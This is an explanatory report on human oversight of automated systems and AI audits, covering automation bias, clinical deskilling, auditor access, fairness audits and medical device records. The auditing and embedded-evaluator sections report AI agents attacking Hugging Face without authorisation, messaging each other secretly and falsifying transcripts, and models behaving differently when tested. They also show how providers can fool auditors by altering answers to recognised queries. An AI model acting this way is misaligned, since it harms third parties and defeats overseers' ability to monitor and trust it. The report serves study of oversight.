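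People supervising an automated car can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes a test-track experiment in which 76 drivers supervised a car that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers probably expected the car to deal with the object. A further analysis of these drives found that only drivers with high trust in the system crashed. A camera that tracks a supervisor's gaze can therefore verify a kind of attention, but not readiness to act.

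### Loss of skill

Supervisors who leave the work to a machine may also lose the skill they need to correct it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies to look for growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that in 1,443 procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of those done before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of those done afterwards.

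That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study was observational and doctors were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. A change in the patients, the workload or the choice of which procedures to do without AI could have caused some or all of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

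| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. The 95% range for the odds ratio, where 1 means no change, was 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced doctors and 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones. The fall in the earlier study corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below both ranges. The Norwegian results therefore make a loss that large unlikely for these doctors, but do not rule out a smaller one.

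This study wasn't randomised either, and it had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies also counted different growths. Together they leave it uncertain whether AI erodes this skill, and they provide little evidence about the effects of relying on a machine for years.

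### Testing the remedies

Explanations are a popular remedy with a mixed record. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether these were right or wrong. Accuracy was no better than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites other work in which explanations reduced over-reliance, but only when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. A camera that circles a supposed crack makes a rejected casting easy to check, but it leaves no mark to check on a casting it wrongly passed.

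*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before seeing it. But an inspector who judges every casting before seeing the camera's result saves no time by having the camera.

Confidence displays helped physicians in a recent randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The display would also help less with errors that all the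 models share. Garg and colleagues found that a model's own confidence is a poor guide on unfamiliar inputs.

Paying people for accuracy has had uneven results. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check suggested carbon dioxide emissions figures against tables in company reports, and bonuses had no consistent effect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which people answered questions about visual details in films with help from a model that was usually wrong. Their accuracy was 9%, compared with 27% without AI, and payment raised it only to 16%.

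Shaw and Nave combined a 20-cent bonus with immediate feedback on each answer. This raised the share of wrong AI advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, but people still followed most of it. The feedback may well have mattered more than the money, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

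A factory usually lacks the labels for such feedback, but it can get them by planting errors. If the company puts castings it knows are cracked into the boxes of passed parts, it can tell operators at once whether they caught them. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, an analysis of 129 studies, indirectly supports this approach. It found that people took over faster if they had already done so earlier in the experiment. But Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an algorithm make mistakes can turn against it even when it outperforms humans. Planted errors could therefore make operators reject more good parts.

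Planted errors also measure how reliably an operator catches errors. If an operator catches 40 of 50 planted cracks, their true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%. The estimate will be too high if the planted cracks are unusually visible, or so numerous that the operator stays more alert than on a normal day.

The value of a second inspector depends on their independence from the first. If two inspectors each miss a quarter of the cracks and their misses are unrelated, only about 6% will get past both, but if they miss the same cracks, the second inspector adds nothing. Showing both of them the camera's verdict pushes them towards the same mistakes, and Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can then make the work look better than it is. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an alternative for X-ray screening, in which the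 AI replaces one of two readers and judges each picture independently.

Workload limits address time and effort. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. An operator who must fill in a form to overrule the camera is likewise allowed to do so but discouraged from it. When Shaw and Nave imposed a 30-second limit on each puzzle, accuracy fell. But even without the limit, people followed most of the wrong advice, so a lighter workload won't eliminate automation bias. Too little work also brings back the problem of long quiet periods.

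### Whether oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms, which people mostly can't do. In an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in their decisions.

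Green's main objection is that, despite such failures, a rule requiring a human supervisor makes flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt when they might otherwise have faced more resistance. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can then blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review this justification.

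Defenders of oversight can reply that these failures depend on how an organisation sets up the job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. The trial with the traffic light shows that a design change can measurably improve supervisors' performance, and a company can test its own staff with planted errors before relying on them.

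This reply rebuts the claim that human oversight is hopeless, but it concedes much of Green's case, because he also asks for evidence that supervisors can do the job. Many rules don't require such evidence. The AI Act's oversight article, for instance, sets no minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch. The remaining disagreement is about what should happen when supervisors fail the test. A company will tend to redesign the job and try again, while Green thinks the agency may have to give up the algorithm. He also wants the agency to ask whether an algorithm belongs in the decision at all, which testing supervisors can't settle.

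## What audits by outsiders can establish

A company that tests its own models and supervisors can keep a bad result to itself. In an audit, outsiders do the checking, though they usually see only what the company lets them see. What they can establish depends on that access and on whether they examined the system the public uses.

### Procedures, outputs and internals

A procedural auditor reads records and interviews staff. In the hypothetical casting cell, those records and interviews can show that the company tested an update before installing it or that the arm kept to its speed limit, but not how many cracked castings the camera passes.

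In an output audit, the auditor scores the system's answers. If the auditor gets a random sample of real cases, the audit can establish the system's past error rate. Otherwise, it can establish only a score on the chosen test set.

An auditor with internal access can also read the signals inside a network, and sometimes the weights or training data. This helps the auditor check whether an answer came from the model and input that the company claims. It can also reveal behaviour that test questions missed, such as a hidden objective. Even with this access, an auditor can't verify how the system will behave in conditions not yet seen.

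Hired auditors and regulators often get something in between, such as documentation, logs or controlled tests, according to Vadlamani and colleagues.

### What access is worth

Deeper access can expose trade secrets and private data, so companies resist it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures what auditors gain from deeper access in three simulated audits. In each, a neural network called a probe acts as the auditor. The researchers varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could make, and its size, as a proxy for computing power.

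- *Fairness gap.* The probe estimates how much more often a model gives a favourable answer to one group than to another. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes.
- *Manipulated answers.* The probe sees a query and a reply, and has to tell whether the developer has substituted the model's reply to some other query. This task used 1,500 small models.
- *Lies.* The probe has to pick out replies in which a language model, on instruction, answered falsely when it could have answered correctly. The four models had 24 to 72 billion parameters.

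The table shows how much each resource helped. For the fairness gap, the figures are reductions in the average error of the estimate, in percentage points. For the other two tasks, they are increases in AUROC, also in points.

| Task | More queries | Larger probe | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 4–10 | 2–10 | 1–3 |
| Manipulated answers | Some, up to about 100 queries per model | Little | About 19 |
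| Lies | 17 without access to internals, 6 with it | At most 3.5 | 13 from one layer of the network, at most 1 from each further layer |

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average outputs for two groups, so an auditor who sees the outputs mainly needs more of them. If the model accepts about 30% of each group, an auditor can estimate the gap to within about 18 percentage points with 100 queries split evenly between the groups, and to within about 3 with 4,000. Computing power may matter less in practice than in the simulation, because an auditor can calculate the gap by subtraction, without training a network.

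By contrast, the probe could not detect manipulated answers from yes-or-no answers alone. Its AUROC stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, however many queries it made. The researchers had chosen plausible replies as substitutes, and a substituted "yes" looks the same as a genuine one.

For lies, extra data could partly replace access to a model's internals. A probe reached 90% with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 92% with 100 transcripts and one layer of the network, and 98% with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. The exception among the four language models was Mistral, where more data could make up for the missing layers.

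These scores are for the type of lie the probe was trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score was 99% on that type and 67% on new types, such as a model denying knowledge that it has. On one new type, the probes did no better than chance for two of the models, and more training data often worsened the results on new types. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. An auditor who clears a model with such a probe has shown, at most, that the model doesn't tell the type of lie the probe was trained on.

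The simulation also gave the auditor advantages that real auditors lack. In the fairness task, the probe learned from more than 1,000 models whose true gaps the researchers knew, while a real auditor has one model and doesn't know its true gap. The small models took only five inputs, and their data were artificial. In the manipulation task, the probe saw genuine internals, although they came from the wrong query. A company could try to fake the internals too, which Goyal and colleagues expect to be harder than faking an answer. Other auditing methods might achieve more with the same resources, so the results don't show the most that an auditor with limited access can do.

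### Auditing until the answer is clear

Auditors pay for queries or face a limit on them, so they benefit from stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Sequential testing, the method that lets a factory look at its results after every casting, makes this possible. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) applies it to models that predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The test asks whether the gap between men and women exceeds 5 points. After each query, it compares the best-fitting explanation with a larger gap to the best-fitting one with a smaller gap. It stops when one fits the answers so far much better than the other, or after 4,000 queries.

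A model with a gap of 17 points failed the audit in all 20 runs, after an average of 191 queries. For a model with a gap of 9 points, the average was 2,349 queries, and a quarter of the runs ended without a verdict. The nearer the gap is to the limit, the more evidence the auditor needs, so a company just over the limit may well avoid a failing verdict. The test seldom gave a wrong verdict, though it failed one compliant model in 10% of runs.

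When the auditor could see the raw score that the model computes before answering yes or no, the audit needed 708 queries instead of 2,349. But it was then testing for a gap in average scores rather than in decisions. Raw scores did not consistently reduce the number of queries for another fairness measure, equal opportunity, which compares how often the model correctly identifies people who earn over $50,000 in each group. When the auditor saw only decisions, 70% to 80% of runs on two models with gaps of about 8 points on this measure ended without a verdict.

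The choice of measure can also decide the result, as in the dispute over COMPAS. One model trained to give both sexes favourable predictions equally often had a gap of only 0.4 points on that measure, but a gap of 32 points in equal opportunity. An auditor could truthfully report that this model passed or that it failed badly, depending on the measure.

### Showing one model and running another

Outside audits assume that the auditor gets the same answers as the public. That was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent case, reported by Reuters, involving the advertising library that Meta provides for regulators and researchers. Meta reportedly tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements,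 ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw a cleaner library, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

A company can do something similar with a model if it can recognise the auditor's queries. It answers most of them honestly and changes a few. If $d$ is the true fairness gap, $\varepsilon$ the largest gap allowed and $n_{\min}$ the number of queries about the smaller group, the number of answers it must change is at least

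$$m = (d-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}.$$

With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, a company that exceeds the limit by one percentage point needs to change only two answers to meet it, while a company that exceeds it by 10 points needs to change 20.

A company can also answer honestly and change the model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, assume that it keeps the same answers for every case the auditor checked and may change any of the others. Suppose a hiring model accepts 150 of 500 men and 125 of 500 women, a gap of 5 points. The company can widen the gap by accepting the 350 rejected men and rejecting the 125 accepted women, 475 changes in all. Each case the auditor has checked rules out at most one of them. If $N$ is the number of useful changes, $B$ the number of cases checked and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group, the company can increase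 the gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}.$$

An auditor who checks 100 applicants cannot rule out a 75-point increase, whichever 100 they choose. To rule out any increase, they would have to check 475.

The result gets worse if the auditor must also measure the current gap accurately. Rejected men and accepted women are the best cases for blocking changes, but a sample of only those cases would give a badly wrong estimate of the gap. The auditor has to use part of the sample for other cases, which leaves the company more room to make changes.

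This is a worst case, because the company in the proof can run any model and wants the largest possible gap. A real company would have trouble explaining why it had stopped hiring women. In experiments with ordinary models, the possible increase was smaller than the formula gives, and auditors did better by checking borderline applicants than random ones. An auditor who returned with new cases would also notice an 80-point gap almost at once. Audits are still useful despite the proof, but a certificate covers only the cases the auditor checked, on the day of the check, so the audit needs repeating.

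Proposed defences rest on assumptions of their own:

- *Planted queries.* The auditor includes some cases for which they already know the model's normal answer, perhaps because they asked the public service anonymously. With 20 of these among 400 queries, a company that changes 20 answers gets caught 64% of the time, but one that changes two gets caught only 10% of the time. The company must be unable to recognise the planted cases.
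- *Hidden queries.* The company answers a long list of cases, and cryptography lets the auditor retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. Godinot and colleagues prove that the company then has to change many more answers to hide the same gap. The auditor still needs planted queries to detect the changes, and needs the power to make the company answer the longer list.
- *Private knowledge.* An auditor who has independent information about the right answers can spot suspicious replies, as long as the company doesn't know what that information is.
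- *Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware.* A company can prove facts about its model without revealing it, or run it on hardware that attests to what is running. Proofs require the company's cooperation and sometimes a great deal of computing, and the hardware is only as trustworthy as its manufacturer.

Even an honest company can accidentally spoil an audit. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the company changed its algorithm without notice.

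### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen job candidates to have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. A common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum.

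For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

Employers without a published audit haven't necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. They may have no such tool, may have decided that their tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That might mean the tools are fair, but employers with bad results also have an obvious reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

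The city's enforcement didn't resolve the question. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. When the auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, three quarters of their calls never reached the department.

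### Investigating the breach of Hugging Face

Outsiders had more access but less time after a serious incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited in two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the conditions they worked under. OpenAI did not have to invite them, and Goyal and colleagues note that the incident fell outside California's reporting law for AI developers, which defines a reportable incident narrowly.

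The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and answered seven questions agreed in advance. Six were about facts such as which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the planned repairs. It also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern and how it had arisen in training.

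The investigators could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't rerun a situation with one detail changed, which is the usual way to find out why a model did something. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

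They concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked in their collection for the agents that had sent them. From this they estimated that the agents in the collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, and OpenAI supplied the fuller set after they pointed out the gaps.

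Three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents overlooked data, reported differences that didn't exist, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR found no case of deliberate deception by its AI assistants but couldn't rule it out. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts.

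OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and METR could say whether the removals mattered. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except in cases marked in the text. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It stands by its findings, but acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

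The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it can't establish how often OpenAI's models behave this way or whether the repairs worked. Customers would probably care most about those two questions.

### Assessors inside the company

An investigation that begins after an incident can use only the evidence that is left. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development. Models can do harm inside the company developing them before release, and much of the risk depends on that company's controls. A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research sells evaluations and wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the incident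 supports its point about timing.

Until recently, outside evaluators worked under much weaker terms. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the model and its written reasoning through OpenAI's API, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. A few months earlier, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had allowed broader access in a trial, each letting METR study its most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026).

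In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the unpublished material and report their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR employees are embedded at Anthropic and that the company can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

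OpenAI followed a month later with four organisations, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced. Each works on an agreed subject.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
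| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the OpenAI projects, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models in training, in tests and in use inside the company try to undermine the mechanisms that control them. The agreement lets Apollo Research explain publicly what it could and couldn't examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Without such a check, outsiders have to take the results of those tests on trust.

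OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think OpenAI's safety programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. An assessor with a fixed assignment can answer the agreed question thoroughly, but employee-level access also lets an assessor come across problems that nobody thought to ask about.

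Giving an auditor access to a company's evidence doesn't guarantee that readers can check the auditor's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list, in general terms, what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and other outside experts can't examine it to see whether they agree with METR's.

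## Field records of medical AI

Assessors inside AI companies can publish only part of what they see. Medicine has a more open record, because the United States keeps a public database of reports about medical devices, and hospitals can compare a device's answers with what later happened to the patients. But the database contains little about accuracy, and the best evidence of how often medical AI errs in use comes from hospitals that made this comparison.

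### Who reports to MAUDE

The FDA's database is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency receives several hundred thousand device reports a year, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the duties below.

| Who reports | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Deaths and serious injuries the device may have contributed to, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
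| Importers | Deaths and serious injuries, and such malfunctions to the manufacturer only | 30 days |
| Hospitals and similar facilities | Deaths, and serious injuries (normally to the manufacturer only) | 10 working days |
| Doctors and patients | Nothing, but they may report voluntarily | None |

A hospital therefore doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, although its staff are the people most likely to see one.

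These rules work better for a pump that stops than for a model that is sometimes wrong. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that tells a patient they have an 80% chance of a disease. If the patient is healthy, the program hasn't necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients the same 80% and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but nobody would report any single case.

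A slow loss of accuracy is hard to report for the same reason. Suppose a program that used to miss 5 in 100 bleeds on head scans now misses 8. The three extra misses look like the other five, so only someone who counts them all will notice the change. A single missed diagnosis can qualify for a report if it contributes to a serious injury, but somebody first has to discover the miss, which may take months, and then connect it with the software. Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a program useless may ignore it, and nobody has to report that either.

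FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using the reports to calculate or compare rates of harm. Many events go unreported, the device may not have been confirmed to be at fault, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device.

### What 943 reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports. Two products accounted for 63% of the reports: a Biomérieux laboratory system that identifies microbes (319) and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor (275). Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are bad, since their makers may just be more diligent about reporting. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, which is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, in which the four most-reported types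 of device account for 82%.

Many reports lacked basic facts, and more so than reports about devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The paper's counts for the second row give 65% instead of 73%, which is still well above 43%.) The missing locations matter especially for learned models, because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another.

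The categories are unreliable too. Two reports were classed as deaths, but neither family blamed the device. One report classed as an injury involved a patient who had serious chest pain after a negative heart analysis. The maker traced the false negative to a human analyst, not the software. Some of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. A remote patient-monitoring platform had only two, but both were about emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

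*From model failure to system harm* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI and patient safety, cites an earlier analysis in which 16% of 266 reports described actual harm. This percentage does not measure how often medical AI harms the people it is used on, and the review found no single estimate of that rate.

Babic and colleagues suggest two reforms. The first would keep MAUDE but add a quarterly update from each manufacturer. The manufacturer would report significant changes to the training data or conditions of use, test whether similar patients get similar results, and assess performance in different groups of patients. The second would rely less on reports of individual events. Each device would carry a label, similar to a nutrition label, describing the patients on whom the developer trained and tested it, and manufacturers, hospitals and regulators would exchange information continually.

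Both would help, but a manufacturer can only report changes it knows about, as Babic and colleagues acknowledge. To measure current accuracy, it still needs the right answers for recent patients. If a label shows that the developer tested a device on white men in New York, a doctor in California has good reason to be careful with other patients but still doesn't know how often the device is wrong about them.

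### Recalls and prior evidence

Recalls are stronger evidence of a problem than reports, because a company has to decide that a fault needs action. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them (4.8%), typically about 15 months after authorisation.

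| Clinical performance study before authorisation | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Public documents don't say | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled, but much of that gap may come from other differences between the groups. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for these, devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% range was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. The researchers counted this as an association because they had required only an 80% probability that the true ratio is above 1. In their model, a typical device with no reported problems has a 3.7% risk of recall in the first year with a study and a 4.9% risk without one, and the ranges around these figures overlap almost completely.

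The type of product mattered more. Companies recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices, and the difference remained large after adjustment. The problems reported for the combined devices included faults in temperature, packaging and electrical parts, so some recalls may have had little to do with a learned model.

Even a strong association wouldn't show that running a clinical study prevents recalls. Companies that run studies may also build better products. Ren and colleagues didn't account for each device's risk or purpose, and they didn't know how often hospitals used it. Recalls also can't reflect faults that nobody has noticed.

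The same data show how much the incident databases miss. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries. For 826 of the 903 devices they found nothing in either, yet companies had recalled 22 of those 826. About half of all the recalls thus concerned devices with no matching report or notice. (The search went by the names of devices and manufacturers, so it may have missed some.)

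### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can find errors that never become incidents. The best-known case involves a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score is high.

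In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with the records of 38,455 hospital stays. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUROC of 63%, while Epic's own figures were 76% to 83%. (Hospital Pharmacy Europe wrongly describes these figures as shares of sepsis cases found.) According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, at the alert threshold the team examined, the model caught 33% of the patients who developed sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, which means about seven false alarms for each correct one.

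Epic and the hospital had partly measured different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, while the hospital looked for the clinical onset of the illness. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order can score well without giving the doctor any new information.

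Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first version of Epic's model produced AUROCs from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic's figures could therefore have been right for the hospitals where it tested the model but of little use for predicting how well it would work at Michigan.

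Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can refit it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had refitted it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUROC ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients.

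The new version is clearly better, but it still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came in the 12 hours before sepsis began. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so Michigan would miss more cases if it used Emory's threshold.

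Even the 60% leaves some patients out. Epic advises against relying on the model in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients whose sepsis appeared in that time. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis cases, so the model caught about 42% of the total. (Doctors may not need a prediction for somebody who arrives with obvious sepsis.)

The labels are also imperfect. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert can prompt a doctor to order them, which makes the alert look correct, and if the model misses a case of sepsis that nobody treats, it doesn't count as a miss. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed the same after the new version was introduced, which is reassuring. But the old version had already been raising alerts at all four health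 systems, so the comparison can't rule out that alerts from either version inflate the rate. The study also wasn't designed to show whether the model saves lives.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### What a hospital's own monitoring detects

Few hospitals have checked a model as thoroughly as Michigan did. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 study, describes the monitoring of AI in radiology as mostly manual and reactive. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, the Mayo Clinic, which monitors 17 programs that its staff developed and that together process over 10,000 sets of images a week. Automatic alerts report crashes daily, staff look at trends weekly, and each program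 has a yearly review that includes its users' opinions.

The monitoring, which began in earnest in 2024, found several problems:

- Two programs stopped receiving images, and their weekly counts fell to zero. In one case somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer recognised it. In the other, the clinic's computer systems had changed, and staff retired the program because a similar one was available.
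- A sudden rise in activity on a third program came from one new user, who was approving its results by mistake while looking for another program's. Staff improved the training materials.
- A program that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing. The yearly review traced this to very large or finely sliced images, most of them from a new type of CT scanner. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the program's outline and 19 minutes with it. Staff stopped sending it such images and began work on a new model.

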